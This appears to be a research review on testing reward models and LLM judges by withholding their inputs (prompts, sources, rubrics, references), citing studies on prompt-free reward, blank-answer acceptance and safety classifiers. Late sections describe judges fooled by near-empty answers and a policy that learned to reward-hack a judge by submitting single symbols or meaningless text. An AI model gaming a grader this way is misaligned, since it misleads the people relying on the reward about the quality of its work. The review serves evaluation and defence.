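Solutions can restate their problems. Suppose the problem is "A box holds 4 pencils. How many pencils are in 3 boxes?" and the solution reads "3 boxes of 4 pencils make 3 × 4 = 12 pencils." A reader can tell from the solution what the question was, much as language models could often infer a missing question from its answer options. A perfect grader would therefore barely change its score when the problem is missing. If the tester instead changes "3 boxes" to "7 boxes" in the problem, the right answer becomes 28, so the solution is wrong and a perfect grader would lower its score sharply. A good grader should therefore react more to changed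 numbers than to a missing problem, because changed numbers contradict the solution, while deletion only removes information that the solution may repeat.

Restatement would also help explain why removing the problem lowered accuracy more on the Llama solutions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model that generated them presumably misreads problems more often than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. If a solution misreads "3 boxes" as "5 boxes" and then calculates correctly, a grader needs to see the problem to notice the error. The reward models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

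But restatement doesn't explain everything. A perfect grader would reject the pencil solution just as firmly under an unrelated problem as under the problem with 7 boxes. The smaller Skywork model's scores changed less when the problem was swapped than when its numbers were changed. In best-of-16 selection, the model also kept about half of its benefit when it received the wrong problem. It apparently relied partly on the solution's quality when the problem didn't help, which fits Xu and colleagues' preferred interpretation.

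Their measurements do not separate the two explanations. They recorded the absolute change in score, which does not show whether the score rose or fell. Changing the numbers should lower the scores of correct solutions and leave those of wrong solutions low, so reporting the two groups separately would show how much of the change was justified. They also tested the number change on only one reward model, and did not test it in the rankings or best-of-N selection. A direct test of restatement would compare solutions that repeat every quantity in the problem with solutions that leave some out. If restatement is the reason, deleting the problem should change scores much more for the solutions that leave quantities out.

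The other explanation applies to rankings and best-of-N selection, which compare candidates for the same problem. Write the score as

$$f(p, y) = a(p) + b(y) + c(p, y),$$

where $a$ depends only on the prompt, $b$ only on the response, and $c$ on how the two fit together. When two responses to the same prompt compete, the difference between their scores is

$$f(p, y_1) - f(p, y_2) = b(y_1) - b(y_2) + c(p, y_1) - c(p, y_2).$$

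The ranking does not depend on $a(p)$, so a stable ranking can't show that the prompt has little influence on the scores. This does not explain why the scores themselves changed little, because a change in $a(p)$ would have been visible there.

The shared term matters when developers compare responses across prompts, for example to choose training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models select the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. The selected responses had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. A test that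 only compares responses to the same prompt therefore cannot detect part of what these reward models add to the selection.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

Training data can allow a grader to succeed without one of its inputs. This problem arose in machine translation quality estimation, where a model uses a source sentence and its translation to predict how good the translation is. *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) found that models could score well from the source or the translation alone. The source sentence can't show how faithfully a system translated it, so it presumably helps predict quality because hard sentences tend to get worse translations.

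A given pair of responses in preference data usually appears under only one prompt, so a reward model may fit the data by learning which response people chose without learning how the choice depended on the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, looked for signs of this in QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on common benchmarks. They took pairs from its training data and replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The reward gap, which is the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses, still centred on its original value.

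They propose to split the reward into two parts:

$$f(p, y) = f_{\text{related}}(p, y) + f_{\text{free}}(y).$$

The prompt-free reward $f_{\text{free}}$ depends only on the response, and the prompt-related reward $f_{\text{related}}$ is the rest of the total reward. Many splits are possible, because one can move any function of the response from one part to the other. Mao and colleagues choose between them using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They require the preferences implied by the prompt-related part to have zero mutual information with the model's prompt-free preferences. Of the splits that meet this condition, they choose the one whose prompt-related preferences have the highest entropy.

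Their solution has a simple form. Let $\Delta(p) = f(p, y_1) - f(p, y_2)$ be the reward gap between two responses under prompt $p$. The prompt-free gap is the number $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim P(p \mid y_1, y_2)}\big[\sigma(\Delta(p) - d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Once $d$ is subtracted from the gap, the model prefers neither response on average over prompts. The left side always falls as $d$ rises, so a binary search can find $d$ without training another model. If the gap is 3, 1 and −1 under three equally likely prompts, then $d = 1$, and the prompt-related gaps are 2, 0 and −2. The value of $d$ can differ from the mean gap because $\sigma$ limits the influence of extreme values. For gaps of 2, 2 and −10, the mean is −2 but $d$ is about 0.9.

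To estimate the expectation, Mao and colleagues draw prompts from the dataset and weight each one by the probability that it would have produced the two responses. If two solutions restate their problem so fully that no other prompt could have produced them, all the weight falls on the original prompt, and the equation gives $d = \Delta(p)$. The whole gap then counts as prompt-free, even if the grader checked every line against the problem. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt-free reward reflects the data distribution as well as the model, so a large value does not by itself prove that the model neglects the prompt.

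A reward model that prefers one response without seeing the prompt isn't always relying on a shortcut. A response full of false statements or garbled sentences is worse than a clear, accurate one under almost any prompt. The part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt therefore reflects both general quality and cues such as length.

### Using the prompt-free gap to choose training data

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which preference pairs the reward model should learn from at each stage. They calculate the prompt-free gap as the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. If it is large and positive, the model already favours the chosen response whatever the prompt, and more training on that pair could strengthen the bias. If it is small or negative, training either teaches the model something about the prompt or weakens an existing bias. The procedure works as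 follows:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs and compute each pair's prompt-free gap under the current model.
2. Divide the batch into small and large gaps by clustering, and smooth the dividing line over successive batches.
3. Update the model on the pairs with small gaps.
4. Return the others to the pool for a limited number of later attempts, since their gaps change as the model learns.

To test this on known biases, they built two datasets from SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit answers. In one, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly raised the prompt-free gap for those pairs and lowered it for the other 20%, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. When the procedure selected the pairs, the prompt-free gaps stayed close to zero and the prompt-related gaps grew.

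In the other dataset, the correct preference depended on the prompt. For half of the SHP pairs, Mao and colleagues added a copy with the preference reversed and an instruction that made the reversed preference correct. If people had chosen the longer response, the instruction in the copy was to respond as briefly as possible, and the shorter response was marked as chosen. For a model that uses only the responses, the original and the copy have contradictory labels. Ordinary training on this mixture produced a reward model with large prompt-free gaps that favoured the responses people had originally rejected.

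They evaluated the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher:

| Training data | Base model | Ordinary training (%) | Training on selected pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, longer response chosen in 80% of pairs | Llama-3.2-1B | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| SHP with reversed copies | Llama-3.2-1B | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| 300,000 pairs from an open preference dataset | Llama-3-8B | 72 | 82 |
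| 300,000 pairs from an open preference dataset | Mistral-7B | 66 | 75 |

The small models trained on SHP remained poor graders, since guessing gives 50%. A model trained only on the original SHP pairs scored 52.0%, so selection recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the reversed copies. The gains on ordinary preference data were larger and exceeded those of RRM, a rival method that adds artificial response pairs to the training data and reached 77% and 70%. Selection also improved the responses the reward model picked. With 32 candidates per prompt and a reward model trained on SHP, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval-2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 44.7%.

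Mao and colleagues do not use the prompt-related reward directly as a score, because the true reward may not be a sum of prompt-free and prompt-related parts. They argue that the prompt-free gap can still help guide training when the split is inexact.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, approach the problem from the other direction. If a response addresses its prompt, they reason, one should be able to recover the prompt from it. They train a decoder to do this and use its error when training the reward model:

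1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four responses each, one from an existing dataset and three from different language models.
2. Convert each response into a sparse vector $u$, which keeps the 192 strongest features that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate features.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding $x$ from $u$, where the embedding comes from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B.
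4. Take the squared error $s = \lVert Lu + b - x \rVert^2$ as a measure of how poorly the response matches the prompt, with $L$ and $b$ as the decoder's weights.

Using four responses per prompt is meant to separate content from style. The responses answer the same request but vary in length and tone, so the decoder should learn to rely on the content they share. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this under strong assumptions, including that a response's embedding is the sum of a part from the prompt's intention and an independent part from style. In practice, style often depends on the prompt. For example, a request for a legal definition gets a more formal answer than a request for a joke.

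The error enters the reward model's loss for each preference pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(p, y_w) - f(p, y_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

If the chosen response $y_w$ has the lower error, the added term is negative, and the model must widen the gap between the two scores to reach the same loss. The trained reward is therefore roughly the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error. Adding the term raised the RewardBench accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter version, built on Gemma 2, from 0.832 to 0.868.

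Lu and colleagues also tested the decoder on its own by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 good responses in a different style while keeping the facts. The decoder's error was lower on the original than on the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. Training on four responses per prompt worked better than training on 80,000 prompts with one response each, so the variety of responses evidently mattered more than the number of examples.

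But the decoder did no better than chance at distinguishing responses that people had chosen from those they had rejected. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error adds something independent of human preferences. The result also fits poorly with their explanation of why the method works, which assumes that chosen responses usually match the prompt's intention better. In mathematics, the weakness makes sense because a wrong solution can restate its problem as fully as a correct one, so the decoder can recover the prompt equally well from both.

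On safety data, the added term would favour a harmful answer over a refusal, because a refusal contains little of the request and so looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the term off when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set amount.

The RewardBench gain doesn't show how much more the new model uses the prompt, because the benchmark never changes the prompt while holding the responses fixed. The same is true of the RewardBench gains Mao and colleagues report. Lu and colleagues also report rewriting tests, in which their model stayed robust when responses became longer or drifted slightly off-topic. Those tests change the response, so they don't show what the model does when only the prompt changes.

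### Scoring each response under other prompts

Deleting the prompt shows how a grader performs without it. To test whether the grader uses the prompt when it is present, the tester can score each response under its own prompt and under wrong ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, scoring each response under its own prompt and under four prompts drawn at random from other examples. If a grader did not use the prompt, the correct one would score highest 20% of the time by chance.

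Another measure was how far the score fell under a wrong prompt, in standard deviations of the original scores. In a harder version, a language model wrote three wrong prompts that were related to the original but asked for something else.

| Reward model | Own prompt scored highest (%) | Fall under a random prompt | Fall under a related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
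| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99 | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99 | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94 | 3.37 | 1.77 |

These reward models use the prompt. When the researchers replaced every response with the same polite stock reply, the original prompt ranked first only 19% to 21% of the time, so the high percentages can't be due to original prompts scoring higher regardless of the response. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning had little effect on the scores, so mere sensitivity to wording can't explain the percentages either.

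This seems to contradict the experiment in which QRM-Llama3-8B kept its reward gaps under other prompts. The models were different, but both results could also hold for a single model. Suppose a reward model gives two responses 5 and 4 points for general quality and adds 3 points to each for being on topic. They score 8 and 7 under their own prompt and 5 and 4 under an unrelated one, so the gap is 1 point either way. The prompt affects each response's score through the topic bonus, but it doesn't affect which of two on-topic responses scores higher. Comparing a response's scores across prompts reveals the topic bonus, while comparing the reward gap across prompts shows whether the model uses the prompt to rank on-topic responses.

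Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also scored every response under one generic instruction, such as "Please respond." This is close to deleting the prompt, but it gives the model an ordinary conversation instead of one with a missing turn. They calculated the share of variation in scores that was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. Across the six reward models, this share ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 with the original prompts and from 0.44 to 0.59 with the generic one. Responses to the same prompt evidently have something in common that affects their scores even when the prompt is absent, perhaps their topic, their length or a restatement of the request.

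The scores were much less useful without the original prompts, though. On HelpSteer, an earlier set of ratings, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction. Removing the prompts therefore eliminated most of the agreement with people about which prompts had received good responses. A tester who looked only at the pattern of variation could miss this and think that the prompt made little difference.

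The comparison of right and wrong contexts can also use images. For a reward model that scores answers about pictures, a tester could pair each answer with its own image, with other images and with a blank one.

### Prompts that change which response is right

Random prompts make every response wrong, so they can't show whether a grader adapts its preferences to what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request, plus four prompts that each make a different response the right one. The items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

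The responses differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. In one item, all the responses explain armed robbery. A terse, formal one goes with a prompt from someone drafting legal documents, and a long, casual one with a prompt from someone preparing a workshop for teenagers. Language models wrote the responses and then the prompts. Two paraphrases of each prompt test whether the grader ranks the responses the same way when the wording changes.

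A grader that ignores the prompt can't be more accurate than chance here. Suppose it gives an item's four responses fixed scores $s_1, \dots, s_4$, with no ties. The benchmark compares any two responses $i$ and $j$ twice, once under each response's prompt. The grader is right under prompt $i$ if $s_i > s_j$ and under prompt $j$ if $s_j > s_i$, so it is right exactly once. Each item has six pairs, so the grader gets six of twelve comparisons right, or 50%. When it has to pick the best of all four responses, it always picks the same one, which is right for one of the four prompts, or 25%. Its ranking never changes between paraphrases, so its consistency is 100%.

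These are some of the results for the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested:

| Grader | Right in pairs (%) | Right in best of four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind to the prompt (calculated) | 50 | 25 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77 | 49.27 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33 | 45.28 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.68 | 39.26 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.01 | 25.15 |
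| Llama-3.1-8B, asked for a rating from 1 to 10 | 30.00 | 9.59 |

On pairs, the best graders score about two fifths of the way from the blind grader's score to a perfect score. RM-Mistral-7B scores almost exactly the same as the blind grader, but its rankings did change with the prompt, since no configuration gave the same ranking for all three wordings more than 60.4% of the time. Those changes were in the right direction no more often than expected by chance.

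A grader can score below 50% without systematically preferring the wrong response, because the benchmark counts ties as errors. A judge that gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 will often rate two competent responses equally, and such ties probably explain much of the 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. Consistency can also mislead on its own, since a grader that never uses the prompt could reach 100%. Qwen3-235B had the highest best-of-four accuracy but kept its ranking across paraphrases in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 58.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

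The labels are open to dispute. Language models wrote the prompts to suit particular responses, other language models checked the match, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of the items by hand. A user drafting legal documents might reasonably prefer a longer definition to the terse one the benchmark counts as right, so even a careful human might score well below 100%. RMGAP also doesn't test whether a grader compares a solution with its problem, because it varies style and checks that the reasoning responses are correct.

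Several reward models were evaluated on both this test and the one with random prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 99% of responses highest when they were paired with their own prompt, but chose the response that suited the user in only 70% of the RMGAP pairs. For URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the figures were 99% and 67%. These models nearly always match a response to its prompt, but are much less reliable at using the prompt to choose between responses that all address it.

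## Language-model judges shown less than the full case

A trained reward model usually receives a prompt and a response, so the prompt is the main thing to withhold. A judge's input can also include source passages, a grading rubric or a reference answer. To interpret a test that withholds one of these, we have to know whether the judge needs it.

### What a judge has to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state the requirement formally, using ideas from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Let $w$ be everything an output $y$ had to respect, such as the retrieved passages or the user's instructions, and let $a(y, w)$ be the correct verdict on $y$. Let $h(w)$ be what the judge sees of $w$. Then $h$ is adequate if

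$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y, w) = a(y, w') \quad \text{for every } y.$$

If two cases deserve different verdicts but look the same to the judge, even a perfect reasoner has to give them the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

One example comes from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors in answers that AI systems wrote from retrieved passages. Someone wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home, and the AI system answered that the passages didn't allow it to work out a figure. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The same reply would have been correct if the passages hadn't mentioned cost, so a judge couldn't tell from the reply alone whether it was wrong.

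A judge without the decisive material can still do better than chance. Suppose a dataset contains sound and defective outputs, and let $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ be how often the judge sees the input $v$ in each group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective outputs the judge flags and the share of sound outputs it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The highest balanced accuracy any judge can reach is

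$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|.$$

Accuracy without the source exceeds 0.5 whenever the visible part differs between the two groups. As with partial-input baselines, the judge may be using an accidental cue in the data or real knowledge. For example, a judge that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia will usually be right to guess that a claim saying so agrees with its source. Above-chance accuracy without the source therefore doesn't measure how well the judge checks claims against sources.

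### Withholding the source

Kumar and his co-authors, who work at Hosho, a company active in AI evaluation, ran experiments on seven public datasets. They kept the judge and prompt fixed and changed only the material the judge saw. On LLM-AggreFact, where people had labeled whether a document supports a claim, they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but their accuracy without the document was almost the same. They note that similar scores from three judges don't establish a limit on what a better judge could do.

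The source did not always help much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On two sets of translations out of English, the share of errors that judges found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when they had the source text. A judge whose verdicts barely change without the source may therefore have been using it poorly.

The result also depends on how the tester counts errors. Gemini judged 400 RAGTruth answers in free text, and the researchers matched its complaints to the errors people had marked. With a lenient method, which used a small language model to do the matching, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. With a strict method, which looked for overlap with text the judge had quoted, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The judge without the source had quoted so much of each answer that its quotations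 covered nearly every error. The LLM-AggreFact result is more reliable because it compares verdicts directly with human labels.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much of the source the judge needs. For 166 RAGTruth answers, they kept only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False positives rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the test missed the target they had set in advance. Unlike the border pixels that were sufficient for image classifiers, the sentences nearest to a claim are the ones a careful reader would check. When the judge received everything except those sentences, its false positives nearly tripled.

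They also ran a swap test with another answer's source, from the same task and of similar length:

| What the judge received with the answer | Share of errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| The correct source | 0.923 | 7.5 |

The judge raised more flags when given the wrong source, and some of the extra flags matched real errors by chance. A tester who measured only the share of real errors found would conclude that an irrelevant document helps.

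Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their targets and 50 went in the predicted direction. The predicted gap between judges with and without the source mostly appeared, but attempts to use information theory to predict results for individual items failed. The records are in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't check that the predictions were written before the experiments.

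### References, questions and requirements

Many evaluation pipelines already have a reference answer, and it is tempting to give that to the judge in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on FRANK, a dataset of news summaries, and on question answering from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and false answers. These are the balanced accuracies:

| What the judge received | News summaries | Question answering |
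|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

An article has many acceptable summaries. If a summary includes a true detail that the reference summary leaves out, a judge that relies on the reference may report the detail as unsupported. When the judge saw the reference as well as the article, the share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31% to 70%. In question answering, where each question has one correct answer, the reference was more useful than the source, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference.

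Showing the judge the question could also make it less accurate. On HaluEval, a judge that saw the question and answer, but no source, flagged 54% of the correct answers. With the answer alone, it flagged 20%, and its balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher, or about 0.79 based on the 0.645 in the table. A judge can hardly tell whether an answer is right without the question, so most of that 0.79 probably comes from differences in how the correct and false answers are written. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and reject anything that differed. The experiment can't confirm this because the two prompts also had different wording.

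In an analysis of the 166 RAGTruth answers, giving the judge a rubric that listed what counts as a defect removed 3.59 false positives per error-free answer, while giving it the source accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors. Kumar and colleagues made this breakdown after their planned one gave a different result, so it needs replication. Still, it suggests that testers who withhold a rubric should report missed errors and false positives separately.

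Withholding material from a judge can also do harm when another model uses the judge's feedback to revise its response. IFEval contains instructions with constraints, such as length limits, that a program can check. Two open models satisfied 84% of these constraints before revising. After revising with feedback from a judge that had seen only the response, they satisfied 70%. With feedback from a judge that had also seen the instruction, they satisfied 88%, about the same as the 87% they reached when told only to revise. Judges in deployment usually see the user's request but may not see constraints stated in a separate system prompt. A follow-up test imitated this situation with 300 responses, and the share of constraints satisfied still fell by 8 points.

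The results on mathematics were less clear. On GSM8K, 88% of the solutions were correct before revision. Feedback from Gemini lowered this to 85% when the judge hadn't seen the problem and to 86% when it had. Gemini's complaints were mostly wrong even when it saw the problem, so the small difference is weak evidence that it ignores the problem. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised accuracy by 5.7 points when the judge saw the problem and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when it didn't. The tester should therefore check that a judge performs well with the whole input before concluding that it neglects part of it.

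### Agreement among judges on a Thai bar exam

Many tasks have no agreed correct score, so researchers often measure how well judges agree with each other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement on essay answers to a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language models scored the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions. Every grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

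For three of the models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro), the researchers also withheld the regulation or the model answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Graders and input | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Three judges, full input | 0.77 |
| Three judges, regulation withheld | 0.57 |
| Three judges, model answer withheld | 0.47 |
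| Three human examiners, full input | 0.36 |

The judges agreed more than the examiners even without the model answer, but this isn't evidence that they graded well. Suppose judge $j$ gives answer $i$ the score $s_{ij} = g_i + e_{ij}$, where $g_i$ is what all the judges respond to and $e_{ij}$ is independent noise. The correlation between two judges' scores is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

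This formula doesn't include the true quality of the answers. If $g_i$ is the length of the answer, three judges can agree almost perfectly and all be wrong. Withholding the model answer wouldn't reduce their agreement, because none of them was using it. If the judges still agree without the model answer, they may share a shortcut, or each may have enough legal knowledge to work out the model answer itself.

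Agreement fell in this study, so the regulation and the model answer evidently made a difference. GPT-5.4 Pro's average score also shifted by 0.87 points on a ten-point scale without the regulation, and one judge's score for a single essay moved by 3.5 points without the model answer. A shift of that size matters more to a candidate near the pass mark than whether the judges still agree.

Nearly all the disagreement behind the low human figure came from three answers to one of the three questions. On the other two questions, examiners and judges agreed equally well, with an alpha of 0.75. The three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation doesn't say how to grade such an answer. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points, while the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 scored close to the two more generous examiners, and none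 consistently matched the strict one. Part of the models' high agreement therefore comes from most of them grading these answers generously, when strict grading was also reasonable.

Without those three answers, the examiners' alpha rises to 0.73, well above the judges' alphas of 0.57 and 0.47 on all 15 answers with material withheld. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few answers. The 95% interval for the judges with full input runs from 0.54 to 0.91, although repeated runs on the same answers stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

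### Answers with no content

These ablations removed grading materials and kept the candidate's answer. The limiting case removes the answer and keeps everything else. A blank response to a question that has an answer deserves no credit, and the judge needs no more information to grade it. Missing material therefore can't explain any credit the judge gives. Carter and colleagues used a similar blank input to exclude default decisions, but this control keeps the rest of the judge's prompt.

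Two earlier findings showed that the control is worth running. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported that a system giving the same irrelevant response to every instruction could reach an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. That response was designed to exploit the benchmark, so the win rate shows what an adversary could achieve, not how an ordinary poor answer would score. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many judges accept nearly empty answers as correct even when the judges have the reference answer.

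Blank answers are closer to a neutral control. Zhao and colleagues gave each judge a question, its reference answer and a response consisting of a single space, and asked whether the response was correct. These are the percentages that some of the judges accepted:

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0 | 70.0 | 17.9 | 57.2 |
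| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 23.8 | 3.1 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 29.0 | 3.9 | 25.5 |
| o1 | 17.2 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 3.9 |

All of these models have successors, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. But they show that high agreement with human graders can be badly misleading. On ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Ordinary test sets contain few blank answers, so a judge can do well on them without having to reject one.

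Withholding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its average acceptance rate over ten nearly empty responses from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. A judge given both the question and the reference may check whether the reference answers the question, and accept the response because the reference does. Without the question, it can only compare the response with the reference, which is usually enough to grade a mathematics problem with a single final answer. On NaturalReasoning, whose questions are more open-ended, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and Zhao and colleagues warn that judges often need the question for such tasks.

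Because prompts affect the results, it is difficult to attribute a failure to the model alone. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with a different prompt and a different set of near-empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of these answers, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, accepted 44.4%. A blank-response control therefore has to use the exact prompt that the judge will use in practice. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, since a judge that rejects every blank may still reward length or an orderly layout.

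### Repairing the judge

Asking the judge to reason before answering, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, did not reliably stop it from accepting nearly empty answers. Zhao and colleagues found that this lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for such answers from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from many subjects, but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

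Training worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had a model write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled these fragments incorrect. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a new judge from Qwen2.5-7B. These are the results, averaged over all the nearly empty answers and all five test sets:

| Judge | Nearly empty answers accepted (%) | Highest rate for any answer and test set (%) | Agreement with people (kappa) |
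|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Trained on ordinary examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Trained on ordinary examples and fragments | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

Most of the average improvement came from the ordinary examples, while the fragments mainly reduced the worst remaining failures. The method teaches the judge to give unfinished solutions no credit, which is reasonable when the judge's task is to compare a final answer with a reference. It would be unsuitable for a process reward model, which has to credit correct partial solutions.

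A model trained on a judge's reward can learn to exploit the weakness without anyone designing a test for it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to check mathematical answers, which raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. They then used it, together with a rule-based checker, to train a policy. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, because the policy had learned to submit single symbols or meaningless text. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a training run in which 200 of the judge's 216 false acceptances were empty answers. It also reports that a hardened judge reduced the average number of false acceptances over ten runs from 655 to 42.

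Huang and colleagues found that judges trained to output a verdict without writing out their reasoning first were much harder to fool. Two such judges accepted only 0.2% of the near-empty answers. When the larger one supplied the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. But the two judges came from the same developers and had their own training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output format.

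## Safety classifiers and the words that trigger them

A safety classifier usually has two verdicts, and a short sufficient part means something different for each. One passage of weapon-making instructions makes a long document harmful, however innocent the rest is. A document is harmless only if none of its passages is harmful. Suppose a text consists of passages $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if passage $i$ is harmful by itself and 0 otherwise. Then

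$$\text{harmful}(x) = \max_i h(x_i), \qquad \text{harmless}(x) = \min_i \big(1 - h(x_i)\big).$$

A text is unsafe if any passage in it is unsafe, so a classifier has to check every passage before it can label the text safe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes a guard model for prompts that applies this rule to long inputs. The system splits the text into overlapping windows, classifies each one separately, and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe.

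A small part of an input may therefore be a legitimate basis for a "harmful" verdict. Testing "harmless" verdicts takes more care, because deleting words from a harmless text usually leaves another harmless text. If a polite letter is cut down to "Dear", the classifier is still correct to call it harmless. A small part is suspicious if it keeps the verdict at "harmless" whatever surrounds it. To look for such a part, the tester keeps it and replaces the rest of the input with text from harmful examples. If the classifier still returns "harmless", it has given too little weight to the harmful text.

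### When context decides the verdict

The formula assumes that each passage is harmful or harmless by itself, which often isn't true. For example, a parent might complain that another pupil called their son a slur, and quote the slur in full. A toxicity classifier may reasonably flag the slur on its own, but the complaint only reports it. A sufficient part justifies the verdict "harmful" only if no plausible context would make that part acceptable. A single word rarely meets that standard, though complete instructions for making a weapon come close.

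When a benign question contains a violent verb, a switch from "harmless" to "harmful" after a deletion is not always a fault. Even a good classifier might flag what remains of the toy classifier's question after "Python process" is deleted.

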